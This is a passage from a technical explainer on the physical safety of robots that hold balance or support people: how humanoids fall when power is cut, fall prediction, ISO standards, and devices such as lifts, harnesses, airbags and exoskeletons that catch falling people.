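| Ambulance in Austin | First responders moved the car | Yes |
| July 4 fireworks | Some cars needed towing | Only those that someone had to tow or drive |
| San Diego trolley tracks | The car reversed through the gate | No, unless a remote driver moved it |
| Broken-down car in the flood | Someone presumably had to retrieve it | Yes |
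| Freeway construction zones | The cars had kept moving | No |

A car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and then drives away after advice from a remote assistant would not count either, because the car still drives itself. The power cut affected far more of the city than the car that broke down in the flood, but only that car would appear in the figures. A rule based on how many minutes a car blocks a lane, however it gets moving again, would include both.

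## Robots that let something fall when the power is cut

A car that loses power stays on its wheels, but a two-legged robot falls over, and a lift without a brake drops the person it is carrying. The motors in the robot and the lift were holding up a weight, so switching them off starts a dangerous movement.

### How a standing robot falls

Engineers often model balance as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod hinged at the floor. The weight represents the robot's centre of mass and the hinge represents its ankles. Once the weight is slightly off-centre, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull grows with the lean. For small leans, the sideways acceleration is the offset multiplied by g/h, where g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height of the centre of mass. The lean therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds. With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, this is about 0.3 s,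 and the lean doubles about every 0.2 s.

Suppose a robot 1.8 m tall has its centre of mass 2 cm too far forward when its ankles go limp. If the rest of its body stays stiff, it leans 30 degrees after about 1.2 s and hits the floor about 0.3 s later. Starting 1 cm too far forward instead would delay the fall by only 0.2 s. In a real power cut, the knees and hips usually go limp too, and the body can then fall almost as fast as a dropped object, which takes 0.4 s to fall 0.9 m.

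If the robot weighs 70 kg, its fall releases up to 70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m, or about 620 J. By comparison, the force-limited arm that reached the limit for a worker's hand at 0.25 m/s had about 0.5 J of kinetic energy. A worker standing 1 m from the robot would have to move back another 0.8 m to get out of its reach, which takes half a second at walking pace after noticing the fall.

A walking robot is harder to stop than a standing one. To come to rest without another step, it needs a foot on the capture point, which is ahead of its centre of mass by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the time constant. At 0.5 m/s this distance is 15 cm, which may already be beyond the toes, and at 1 m/s it is 30 cm. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride will therefore fall even if all its motors still work.

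### Cutting power, crouching or standing still

A humanoid can respond to a stop command in three main ways, which roughly correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | What has to keep working | Result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Nothing | The robot is on the floor in about 0.4 to 1.5 s | It lands on someone |
| Crouch or kneel, then cut the power | Motors, sensors, balance control and battery, for a second or two | The robot rests on the floor | It keeps moving in the meantime, and a fault halfway down still causes a fall |
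| Stand still and keep balancing | The same parts, for as long as it stands | The robot is ready to resume work | It may step or swing an arm to stay upright |

Crouching removes most of the energy in a controlled way. If the robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.3 m in 1.5 s, its motors absorb about 410 J, an average of 275 W. But the robot has to end in a posture that needs no balancing, such as kneeling with its hands on the floor. A low crouch on two feet is not enough, because a short inverted pendulum tips faster than a tall one, and at 0.3 m the time constant is only 0.17 s.

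Standing still is the gentlest response when a person comes close to a robot that is working properly. This fits badly with DGUV's rule that a safety system must monitor the standstill, because a balancing robot is never quite still. If the monitor cut the power whenever a joint moved, the robot would fall over, so the monitor has to allow some swaying and perhaps a step.

Brakes on the joints, like those of a factory arm, would lock the robot in position, but it would stay up only if it was already at rest with its weight over its feet. If the feet extend 12 cm in front of the centre of mass, a steady push of about 70 N at chest height tips the 70 kg robot over. That is half the force a factory robot is allowed to exert on a worker's chest.

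The best response depends on the reason for the stop. If a worker's sleeve is caught in the robot's elbow, the robot could be designed to cut power to its arms while its legs keep balancing. If the balance controller itself has failed, the robot can neither crouch nor stand, and cutting the power may be the only way to stop it thrashing. This is acceptable if nobody is within reach, so humanoids that work inside a fence can follow the old factory rule of cutting the power, although the fall would damage the robot.

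A designer can also avoid the problem by giving the robot wheels. In its guidance on care robots, ISO (2019) works through the example of a 150 kg household robot with an arm on a four-wheeled base. It weighs more than twice as much as the humanoid but does not need its motors to stay upright. However, it can work only on flat floors without steps.

### What the red button does on a legged robot

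Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for the four-legged RBQ robot, describes two emergency controls. The red button on the robot's back puts all the joints into "high damping", in which they resist being moved but no longer accept commands, so the robot may sink to the floor. The emergency button in the control app cuts the power to all the motors.

Damping is a useful compromise for a four-legged robot, because the legs fold slowly under its weight. It would help a two-legged robot less. Damped knees slow a collapse straight down, but a robot toppling forward pivots on the front edge of its feet, where there is no joint to damp.

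The RBQ, a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, can slide, roll or fall on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor after its motors are off, because its legs do not lock. The company tells users to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching, and to allow about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground.

The manual tells users to press the button immediately if they see abnormal motion or someone risks being hit or pinched, but not to use it for everyday stops, because each unnecessary press takes away the robot's controlled stability and can add risk. On a factory arm, by contrast, a needless emergency stop mostly wastes time and wears the brakes.

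### Predicting a fall

A robot can crouch or step in time only if it detects early that it is going to fall. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2023) presents a warning program for Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that is 1.6 m tall and weighs 48 kg. A small neural network uses the last ten readings of the robot's posture and movement, which cover about a quarter of a second, to predict whether it will fall. If the network predicts a fall, two more networks estimate how much time is left before it happens.

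The researchers trained the program on simulated pushes to the robot's back, some lasting only 0.075 s and others building up gradually. Digit's standing controller could withstand sudden pushes of up to 207 N but gradual ones of only about 29 N, the weight of a 3 kg bag. Leaning lightly on the robot could therefore topple it more easily than a sharp knock would.

In simulation, the program detected falls an average of 1.52 s before the robot reached the floor, with no false alarms. Mungai and colleagues had set 0.2 s as the minimum useful warning. They also pushed a real Digit with a pole, 53 times without making it fall and 28 times hard enough that it would have fallen. The program classified all of these pushes correctly. This is encouraging, but a program with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about a 7% chance of classifying all 53 harmless pushes correctly.

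Earlier warnings came with more false alarms. One version of the program gave 1.79 s of warning but had a false-alarm rate of 27%. When the researchers raised its confidence threshold for giving a warning from 50% to 90%, the false alarms disappeared and the warning time fell only slightly, to 1.66 s.

In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) then ran the program live, with a recovery controller that took over after each warning. In simulation, the warnings came an average of 1.17 s ahead, there were again no false alarms, and the robot stayed up in 97% of the cases in which it would otherwise have fallen. The recovery rate is more informative than the warning time, which is measured until the robot is almost on the floor, long after it could have recovered. On the real robot, the program predicted seven falls, an average of about 1 s ahead. Nobody knows how many of these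 were false alarms, because the recovery controller took over every time.

The program did worse when the simulated pushes came from new directions. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested pushes at 16 points on the front, back and sides of the body, and the false-alarm rate rose to 8% overall and 13% for pushes from the side. Retraining with sideways pushes cut the rate to 0.3% or less, but the program then took almost 0.2 s longer to react.

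If people and boxes bump into a robot 100 times a shift without endangering its balance, a false-alarm rate of 8% would make it respond needlessly eight times a shift, and a rate of 0.3% about once in three shifts. A needless step is a nuisance, but cutting the power makes the robot fall, so fall prediction is better suited to starting a recovery or a crouch than to switching the motors off.

The robot stood still in all these tests. It is harder to tell whether a robot is falling when it is walking with a heavy box, because a normal stride looks like the start of a fall. The real robot was also attached to a slack overhead cable, so the tests show how well the program protects Digit, but not what would happen to a person beside it.

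Other researchers work on getting the robot up again. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller to walk, stand up after a fall and carry on. It succeeded in about 97% of simulated attempts and also worked on a real humanoid weighing 64.5 kg. A robot that can stand up by itself saves a warehouse from sending someone to lift it. But if it has fallen on a person, it should stay down until someone has checked, for the same reason that the Cruise car should not have pulled over after its collision.

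### A standard for robots that have to balance

No ISO safety standard yet covers balancing robots in industry. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for a new standard, explains why. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for care robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

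The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously by remote control, or any use in homes and hospitals. Part 2 will cover the robots' installation.

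In mid-2026 the national standards bodies on the committee were reviewing the text as a committee draft. A committee draft normally goes through a wider enquiry before publication, so manufacturers will probably have to wait until at least 2027 for the published standard. The German institute DIN has already begun a project to adopt the standard, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* (2026).

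At a trade fair in May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said that the humanoid industry lacked even the basic red button that brings a robot to a stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). A button that cuts the power is easy to fit, as the RBQ shows. But a humanoid needs a button that leaves it in a safe state, which is possible only if the robot has a reliable way to get down.

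Wise also explained why humanoid makers cannot simply copy the rules for mobile warehouse robots, which rely on separation monitoring. Those robots do not fall over when they stop and do not have to touch anything to do their job, whereas a humanoid is useful because it picks things up. Wise counted "zero" humanoids that could safely share a space with people, even without working on the same object. At the fair, Digit was moving boxes in an enclosed area.

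Tech Briefs names three leaders of the American delegation. Two work for companies that make legged robots, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, and the third works for the trade association A3. They know a great deal about how these machines fall, but their employers also have an interest in requirements that existing robots can meet.

Independent tests would help check this. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM International, ranks stability as the main safety concern for humanoids. Prather wants test organisations to define how to measure stability, and bodies such as ISO to set rules for what a robot must do when it starts to lose its balance. Without a common measurement, two manufacturers could both call their robots stable even if one robot withstands a push of 200 N and the other only 30 N. *Safety Engineering for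 Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise finds that the main standards lag behind the technology.

### Holding a person up without power

A robot that supports a person might drop them when the power is cut. The usual protection is passive holding, in which the mechanism keeps its position without electricity.

One method is a spring-closed brake like those in factory arms. An arm supporting an 80 kg person 0.6 m from its joint puts a load of 80 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 470 newton metres, on the joint. If the motor drives the joint through a 100:1 gearbox, a brake on the motor's shaft has to hold only about 4.7 newton metres, so it can be small and cheap. But if the gearbox breaks, this brake is no longer connected to the arm and can't hold it up. A brake on the joint itself still could, but it would have to be strong enough to hold the full 470 newton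 metres.

The other common method is a screw drive that the load cannot turn backward. A screw thread is a ramp wound around a shaft, and the load stays put as long as the friction coefficient is greater than the slope of the ramp. A thread with a mean diameter of 20 mm that rises 4 mm per turn has a slope of 4 ÷ (π × 20), or about 0.06, so it holds with a friction coefficient of 0.15. A ball screw runs on rolling steel balls and has so little friction that the load would turn it and descend. The friction in the locking screw also wastes energy, and only about 30% of the motor's work goes into lifting. Grease and vibration can reduce the friction, so a careful designer adds a brake.

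Some machines can hold their position without power more easily than others. A patient lift can stop anywhere without dropping the person in the sling. A powered wheelchair needs only wheel brakes, but a person carrier that balances on two wheels tips over without power, much like a humanoid.

A walker, a wheeled frame that a person leans on while walking, must not roll away or stop abruptly. Suppose a user weighing 75 kg is walking at 0.8 m/s. If the wheels lock and the frame stops within 5 cm, the user's arms must push with about 480 N to stop the body in the same distance. If the frame takes 40 cm to stop, 60 N is enough, and the user has time for another step. The brakes therefore need to close gradually, even when the power has failed.

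The choice is hardest for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. If it supports someone with paralysed legs and its joints go limp, the wearer collapses. If the joints lock, the wearer is held rigid and a light push can topple them. Damped joints let the wearer sink more slowly but don't prevent toppling, so the wearer still needs crutches or a helper. Unlike someone leaning on a walker, who can let go, the wearer is strapped in and can't get out in time.

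### Getting the person down again

A machine that holds its position can leave someone hanging or trapped. A person in a sling may be in pain, need the toilet or have trouble breathing. A sit-to-stand aid, which helps a person up from a chair, might lock when the user is halfway up with bent knees, and few frail people can hold that position for long. If the machine has closed on an arm or a foot, passive holding keeps it closed, as with the factory robot that stopped while crushing a worker's hand.

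These machines therefore need a way to lower the person by hand. On a hydraulic lift, a carer can open a valve that lets the fluid out through a narrow passage, which limits how fast the person descends. At 5 cm/s, a person hanging half a metre above the bed reaches it in 10 s. A brake can have a release lever, but whoever pulls it needs some way to control the descent, or the person being lifted will drop.

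A locking screw keeps the person from falling, but it also prevents a rescuer from using gravity to lower them. The rescuer has to turn the screw with a crank instead. The screw in the example would need 125 turns to come down half a metre, which would take about two minutes at one turn per second.

A small reserve battery is often a better solution. Even with friction, the screw needs only about 500 J to lower an 80 kg person by half a metre, and a phone battery stores about 50,000 J. But the battery helps only if the motor and its controller still work, so the machine also needs a crank or a valve.

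Someone also has to be there to use it. In a hospital a nurse may arrive within a minute, but an old person who lives alone may hang in a lift until the next visit. The control should be within the user's reach if the user can work it, and the machine should call for help as soon as it locks. Before lowering anyone, the helper has to check that there is a bed or chair underneath and that no feet are in the way.

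Dropping a person is still the worse accident. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that falls from patient lifts have caused head injuries, broken bones and deaths. Holding the person first and lowering them afterwards is therefore a sound default, provided the wait is minutes, not hours.

### A lifting linkage that locks where it stops

E-BAR, a robot developed at MIT, helps elderly people stand up, sit down and walk. A linkage raises and lowers the handlebars that support the user. It locks wherever it stops, so if the power fails halfway up, the user still has the same support.

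The linkage takes about 45 s to rise fully, and this slow speed is itself a safeguard. If a software error moves the handlebars the wrong way, they travel only about 2% of their range each second, so the user has time to notice and press a button.

However, a user who feels faint halfway up needs to sit down soon. If the linkage moves at the same speed in both directions, the way back down takes over 20 s, and without power the user stays where they are until someone helps. A person who trips falls in about a second, far too fast for the linkage to follow, so E-BAR uses separate airbags to catch them.

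### What ISO 13482 asks for

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014, the current edition), is the main safety standard for care robots outside medicine. It treats stopping and stability control as separate safety functions. A manufacturer who relies on either to reduce a risk must make it reliable enough for the harm that its failure could cause. The manufacturer must first try to remove hazards through the design itself, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings in the manual. This order puts a wheeled base or a linkage that locks ahead of a balance controller.

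The standard defines a protective stop as one that allows an "orderly cessation of motion". A humanoid's collapse hardly fits this definition. Because care robots work so close to people, under ISO's guidance they may also reach a safe state by adjusting their speed or steering around a person instead of making a protective stop.

The definition of a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard" is less helpful for lifts. A lift that has just locked with a person in the sling meets this definition, even if nobody will come for hours.

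The standard also does not cover many machines that carry people. A machine's intended use determines which rules apply, so two identical exoskeletons can come under different rules.

| Machine | Which standard applies |
|---|---|
| Humanoid in a warehouse | ISO 25785-1, once it is published |
| Humanoid that fetches things in a home | ISO 13482 |
| Exoskeleton that helps a nurse lift a patient | ISO 13482 |
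| Exoskeleton that makes up for a patient's disability | Medical device standards |
| Robot that moves a patient from bed to wheelchair | Medical device standards |
| Self-balancing person carrier | ISO 13482 (2014), but not the draft revision |

A robot that steadies an old person could belong to either group, depending on whether its maker sells it as a convenience or as a treatment for a disability.

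### The revision and its critics

ISO has been revising the standard for several years. A draft for comment (ISO, 2024) widens it from personal care robots to service robots in general. The draft has clauses on power failure, instability while carrying a load and loss of power in wearable robots. It drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as awaiting approval in mid-2026. The 2014 edition applies until the new one appears.

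Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, thinks the revision does too little. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that it helps manufacturers identify hazards but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other. For example, testing a robotic walking aid alone would not reveal that the user leans harder when the robot slows, and that the robot treats the extra force as a change in the user's intention.

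The complaint about limits is well founded. According to the 2014 edition, no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time. The limits for factory robots came later and apply to working adults. An 85-year-old with brittle bones may break a hip in a collision that would only bruise a warehouse worker. Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, and says that older people are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

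Lee is only partly right about test methods. ISO (2020) published tests for care robots, including braking on uneven grip, turning on a slope and driving down a step at full speed. It also describes a dummy that can replace the rider on a self-balancing carrier. But the tests are guidelines, and manufacturers choose which ones to use. ISO advised care in applying them because few laboratories could run them and nobody had compared results between laboratories.

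Governments, not ISO, are responsible for enforcement. The 2024 draft contains annexes that link its clauses to European machinery law, so the European Union could recognise the revision as it did ISO 10218. But a regulator can check a robot only against requirements specific enough for the robot to fail them. For a machine that holds a person up, useful requirements would limit how far the person may drop when the power fails and how long they may be left hanging, and would require that a helper who has never seen the machine can get them down.

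## Catching a person who is falling

A patient lift protects the person in its sling by holding still, but a robot accompanying someone who trips has to move towards them fast and grip them hard enough to carry their weight. Factory safety standards try to prevent both actions. The potential benefit of catching people is large. *Accuracy of Kinovea software in estimating body segment movements during falls* cites estimates that falls cause 95% of hip fractures and up to 80% of traumatic brain injuries in older adults.

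### How a person falls

Much of what researchers know about real falls comes from cameras in care homes. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* divides a fall into initiation, descent and impact, and notes that residents often rotate on the way down. The direction in which someone starts to fall therefore does not reliably predict how they will land.

*Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* (Bolli and Asada) cites two timings from other research. Older people start to descend 0.69 s on average after losing their balance, and software can reliably predict the fall about 0.25 s before the descent. The table adds the reaction time of healthy adults' balance reflexes, which is about 0.12 s according to *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (Tagliaferri and Kang, 2026). The last row assumes that the pelvis drops 0.8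 m in free fall.

| Time after losing balance | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A foot slips or catches on something |
| 0.12 s | A healthy adult's balance reflexes respond |
| 0.44 s | Software can reliably predict the fall |
| 0.69 s | The body starts to descend |
| 1.1 s or later | The pelvis hits the floor |

Until the descent starts, the person may still recover by taking a quick step or grabbing a rail. After that, they usually need something to hold them. Some falls, such as those caused by fainting, leave less time than average.

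In that time a robot has to detect the fall, decide to act, get hold of the person and slow them down. If it recognises the fall at 0.44 s and must be holding the person by 0.69 s, it has a quarter of a second to move. A robot standing 1 m away would have to average 4 m/s, and a separation monitoring system would stop it on the way. The machines researchers have built to catch people therefore surround the user, or are attached to them, before a fall begins.

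### How soon the catch has to begin

According to *A Dual-Motor Actuator for Ceiling Robots* (Lalonde, Denis and colleagues, 2024), a lift that catches a falling patient must stop them within 0.4 m, about knee height. It should also slow them at no more than 1 m/s², the point at which discomfort begins, although people can tolerate up to 2 m/s².

A body slowing at a constant rate a can stop within a distance d only if its initial speed is at most √(2ad). For 1 m/s² and 0.4 m, this limit is 0.9 m/s, which a person in free fall reaches after 0.09 s. The table also gives the limits for harder catches and the force needed to catch a 90 kg person.

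| Deceleration | Highest speed when the catch begins | Time in free fall to reach it | Force on a 90 kg person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s | 0.09 s | 970 N |
| 2 m/s² | 1.3 m/s | 0.13 s | 1,060 N |
| 5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 0.20 s | 1,330 N |
| 10 m/s² | 2.8 m/s | 0.29 s | 1,780 N |

A person, like a humanoid robot that loses power, falls more slowly if their body stays stiff than if their knees give way. A person who topples stiffly, with their centre of mass 1 m above the floor, takes almost 0.4 s to tip from 10 degrees to 32 degrees, when their downward speed reaches 0.9 m/s.

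The comfort limits come from a study of ride quality in self-driving cars, and they seem too strict for an emergency. Someone who drops 0.8 m hits the floor at 4 m/s. If the floor stops them within 3 cm, the average deceleration is about 260 m/s². Being caught at 10 m/s² would be unpleasant but far gentler than hitting the floor. The robot could also start that catch three times as late as a catch at 1 m/s².

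Even the gentlest catch in the table requires about seven times the 140 N of force that a factory robot may exert on a worker's chest. The pressure limits are easier to meet, because a robot that spreads 1,060 N over 220 cm² applies only about 5 N/cm², a small fraction of the factory limit for the chest. A catching device therefore needs a large, soft contact area.

### Airbags around the hips

E-BAR, the MIT robot whose lifting linkage locks wherever it stops, follows its user from behind with a padded, U-shaped fork around their body. Four airbags lie flat against the inside of the fork. When they inflate, on each side a large one grips the hips and a smaller one keeps the user from pitching forward.

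Bolli and Asada wanted the airbags to take hold within 0.25 s, the time between a reliable prediction and the start of the descent. For the first 0.2 s, a valve connects them to a tank of air at 276 kPa, which fills them to 80–90% of capacity. The supply then switches to a regulated 70 kPa, which fills them completely within another 0.05 s and makes up for small leaks. Each airbag is a heat-sealed plastic tube reinforced with duct tape and has a layer of neoprene foam to grip the user's clothes.

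The airbags hold the user up by friction, and the weakest grip is between the clothes and the skin. Bolli and Asada assume a friction coefficient of 0.51 and a contact area of 110 cm² on each side. The friction is then 2 × 0.011 m² × 70,000 Pa × 0.51 = 785 N, which equals the weight of an 80 kg person. That is enough to hold a person of that weight at rest, but it cannot slow one who is moving down. To slow them at 2 m/s², the airbags would need about 132 cm² of contact on each side.

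In the tests, small leaks kept the airbags from reaching full pressure. They still steadied the user, who nevertheless slipped down onto the fork.

Nobody has yet shown that E-BAR can catch an unexpected fall. MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* explains that a person operates the robot by remote control and that its airbag system does not predict falls. If a helper triggers the airbags 0.3 s after the fall begins, they take another 0.25 s to fill, and by then a user in free fall is on the floor.

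According to MIT News, one older volunteer tried the robot in household tasks such as picking something up from the floor. Because of restrictions from MIT's ethics board, "an adult" took over the riskier tasks, which presumably included the fall. Bolli and Asada plan to add automatic detection of falls, and a colleague in their laboratory is working on predicting them.

### A harness that locks

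Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore strap the user to the robot beforehand, so it doesn't have to reach them in time when they fall. Their Mobile Robotic Balance Assistant (MRBA) is a powered wheelchair that follows its user when they get up and walk. Two jointed arms connect it to a belt around the pelvis and a harness around the thighs. The arms move freely in the horizontal plane, so the user can sway and turn. When the robot detects a loss of balance, brakes lock the arms and the wheels stop. *Mobile Robotic Balance Assistant (MRBA)* (Li, Foo and colleagues, 2023) gives the mechanical response time as 0.28 s.

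The imagined robot in the hospital corridor did much the same when it locked its wheels and let the old man fall. But he was only leaning on that robot, while MRBA's user is strapped to it, so stopping is the right response here. A person in free fall would drop 38 cm in 0.28 s, but MRBA's arms do not move up and down, so the straps should take the user's weight before the brakes close.

The difficulty is knowing when to lock. In a first experiment, a machine pulled on the left leg of healthy young adults to make them trip, slip or buckle at the knee. Sensors that measured the vertical force on the arms detected 68% of these disturbances but also gave false alarms in 24% of normal walks. The volunteers had such good balance that many of the disturbances hardly affected them.

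In a second experiment, eight healthy young adults fell on purpose 96 times while reaching for something or walking. With a higher threshold, the force readings identified about 94% of the falls and gave no false alarms in 48 normal walks. Li and colleagues chose the threshold to suit these same trials, so it would probably do worse with new users. The 94% is the share of falls detected, not caught, and they calculated it from recorded data. The volunteers had a button for locking the robot themselves.

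Physiotherapists also imitated patients' falls in the robot and judged its performance adequate. But the only patient in the study, a 54-year-old woman with a spinal cord injury, had a false alarm on each of her four walks. She leaned on the robot as she walked, so the force was always above the level that indicated a fall in healthy volunteers.

The robot's successor, the Dynamic Robotic Balance Assistant (DRBA), responds to a rapid change in force instead of a high force. *DRBA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds, one for the change on either side of the body, to detect a sideways fall, and one for the change on both sides combined, to detect a downward fall. A patient who leans on the belt with a steady 200 N no longer sets off an alarm, but a patient who sinks slowly might not set it off either. Therapists can adjust both thresholds for each patient. After a catch,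 the user presses a button to unlock the arm.

Nine patients aged 69 to 88, eight of whom had had a stroke, tried DRBA on a 10 m walk. After practising with the robot, they walked faster and took longer steps with it than with a crutch and a therapist's help. Wang and colleagues measured how well the patients walked, but did not test whether the robot could catch them.

### Twenty-nine patients and no falls

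News reports describe better results for MRBA. Getahun (2022), in *A robot named Mr. Bah*, writes that it prevented every fall in a trial with 29 hospital patients, who each used it for three days. New Atlas (2022) reports that none of the participants fell. These claims differ, because all the participants could have stayed upright without the robot ever catching anyone.

MedPath's trial registration *SG Healthcare and Assistive Robotics Programme (SHARP)* appears to describe the same trial. The registered trial had no comparison group and excluded patients who could not understand simple instructions or who had orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing up that can cause falls. The main measure for MRBA was how well it helped patients walk and do standing tasks such as dressing.

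The registration allows for three 90-minute sessions a day, so 29 patients would have used the robot for at most 392 hours. That may be too short for even one fall. *Fall incidents unraveled* describes three frail older people who fell 30 times in 17 months. If researchers observed all three throughout, each fell about once every 52 days, or 730 waking hours. At that rate, the chance of no falls in 392 hours would be nearly 60% even without a robot. Patients practising walking may lose their balance more often, so MRBA may well have caught some of them, but Getahun gives no number.

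The developers have since split the design into two versions. The home version keeps the name MRBA and is still in development, and the version for institutions is called DRBA. *AI-driven robot helps seniors stay active, prevents falls at active ageing centres* (Tan, 2026) reports that older people in Singapore have used DRBA in Zumba classes since August 2025. One of them, a 66-year-old stroke survivor, could not have stood through the class without it, which is a benefit even if the robot never has to catch him. The inventor told Tan in January 2026 that he hoped for approval from Singapore's health regulator by June.

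### A ceiling lift that brakes the fall

Lalonde and colleagues, at the Université de Sherbrooke in Canada, built a lift that hangs from the ceiling and holds the patient by a strap and harness. An ordinary patient lift is too slow to follow someone who is standing up. This one has two motors. A strong, slow motor lifts patients, and a weaker, faster one is used for exercises, during which the lift supports part of the patient's weight and follows their movements.

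In the tests, the lift started to brake when the strap unwound at 0.9 m/s. People normally stand up at no more than about 0.35 m/s, so ordinary movements should not trigger the brake, though dropping heavily into a chair might. A disc brake slows the fast motor until the strong motor can take the full load. The lift then raises the patient to the height where it detected the fall, so they can stand up and carry on.

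The researchers dropped weights of 68, 90 and 113 kg and measured how far each one fell after the lift detected the fall.

| Weight | Hardest braking | Braking set to 2 m/s² | Braking set to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 kg | 0.09 m | 0.18 m | 0.28 m |
| 90 kg | 0.18 m | 0.26 m | 0.30 m |
| 113 kg | 0.25 m | 0.34 m | 0.45 m |

Only the heaviest weight with the gentlest braking exceeded the 0.4 m limit. The average force on the 90 kg weight at the middle setting was about 1,020 N, close to the calculated 1,060 N.

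The brake is too weak to catch much heavier patients, although the lift can hoist 318 kg. Lalonde and colleagues conclude that a product would need a faster, stronger brake. They also suggest a brake that is normally closed, like those in factory arms. A small motor has to close the prototype's brake, so a power cut during an exercise could leave the patient without support.

A weight also falls straight down, while a person who trips swings forward on the strap. Apart from the tests with weights, the paper describes only one trial of a fall, which a person simulated. Eight healthy adults tested how steadily the lift supported them while they walked, but not how well it caught them.

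### An inflatable skirt

The FallGown, from Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania, is a cone-shaped skirt of air-filled pouches that reaches from the waist to the floor and fastens to a climbing harness. If the wearer leans too far, the skirt props them up. It does not have to detect a fall, so it cannot give a false alarm, and it works without power once inflated.

In *FallGown* (Coram, Lei and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers wore the skirt and leaned slowly in each direction until the skirt held them or they fell onto an air mattress. The table shows how many falls each version of the skirt prevented.

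| Version | Width at the floor | Forward | Sideways | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pouches | 1.04 m | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 10 pouches | 1.26 m | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 12 pouches | 1.40 m | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| 12 pouches and a wheeled frame | 1.40 m | 3 of 3 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

The only failure with the frame happened when a wheel came off. Without the frame, the top of the skirt was level with the researcher's centre of mass, so a stiff body could tip over the edge. Bending the knees lowered the body and kept it inside. The frame raises the skirt by about 10 cm and stiffens its base.

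A slow lean is a much easier test than a trip at walking speed, and Coram and colleagues leave tests with older people for future work. The skirt also takes about 15 minutes to inflate. On a wooden floor it drags with a force of 21 N, which the researchers estimate would make walking about 30% more strenuous. The frame reduces the drag but stops the skirt from squeezing through doorways. The skirt was designed for dance or tai chi classes, where these drawbacks matter less.

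### Helping the legs recover

A hip exoskeleton may help a person recover their balance before they start to fall, but it cannot hold them up once they are falling. Tagliaferri and Kang tested one on eight healthy young adults, who wore an overhead safety harness and walked on a treadmill while one of its belts suddenly slipped. Motors at the hips could apply up to 18 newton metres of torque, and they began pushing the slipping leg 10 milliseconds after the slip, long before the wearer's own reflexes could respond.

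The researchers tried pushes of five strengths and five durations. To judge stability, they measured how much the body's total rotation varied during the slip and the next step. Short, strong pushes threw the trunk forward, which made the wearers less stable than they were without the exoskeleton. Longer pushes helped. With each person's best setting, the variation was 27% smaller than without the exoskeleton. Tagliaferri and Kang picked the best of 25 settings and measured the improvement in the same trials, so part of the 27% may be luck. A controller designed to save energy during normal walking gave no significant benefit.

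The best setting differed from person to person, so a manufacturer might have to tune each device to its wearer. In *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking*, Chen, Akinniyi and Zhang (2026) tried to do this with less data. They combined seven measures of balance into one score and calculated how likely each of 46 settings was to be the best for a given person. For each of three healthy young adults, they narrowed the choice to between one and five settings with 80% probability. But each volunteer still had to go through 184 slips with assistance and 40 without, which few doctors would ask of a frail 85-year-old. Chen and colleagues hope that narrowing the choice early will shorten future experiments.

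Detecting the slip is a separate problem. In Tagliaferri and Kang's experiment, the treadmill's control system sent the exoskeleton a signal when the slip began. Outside the laboratory, the exoskeleton would have to detect the slip from the wearer's movements, and any delay in doing so would leave it less time to act before the wearer's reflexes did.

A simpler device may help people who are standing. *Improved Postural Stability Using a Lightweight Semi-Active Soft Back Support Device* (Khatavkar, Sun and Lee, 2026) found that a soft support that helps straighten the trunk improved wearers' recovery when something disturbed their balance. The study tested it on five healthy people.

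### Acting before the person loses balance

A robot that acts earlier can move slowly and doesn't need to grip anyone. *Risk-Aware Decision Making for Service Robots to Minimize Risk of Patient Falls* (Sabbagh Novin, Yazdani and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner for a robot that brings a walker to a hospital patient. The planner predicts where the patient is going, scores the risk of a fall along each possible route, and chooses when and where to deliver the walker.

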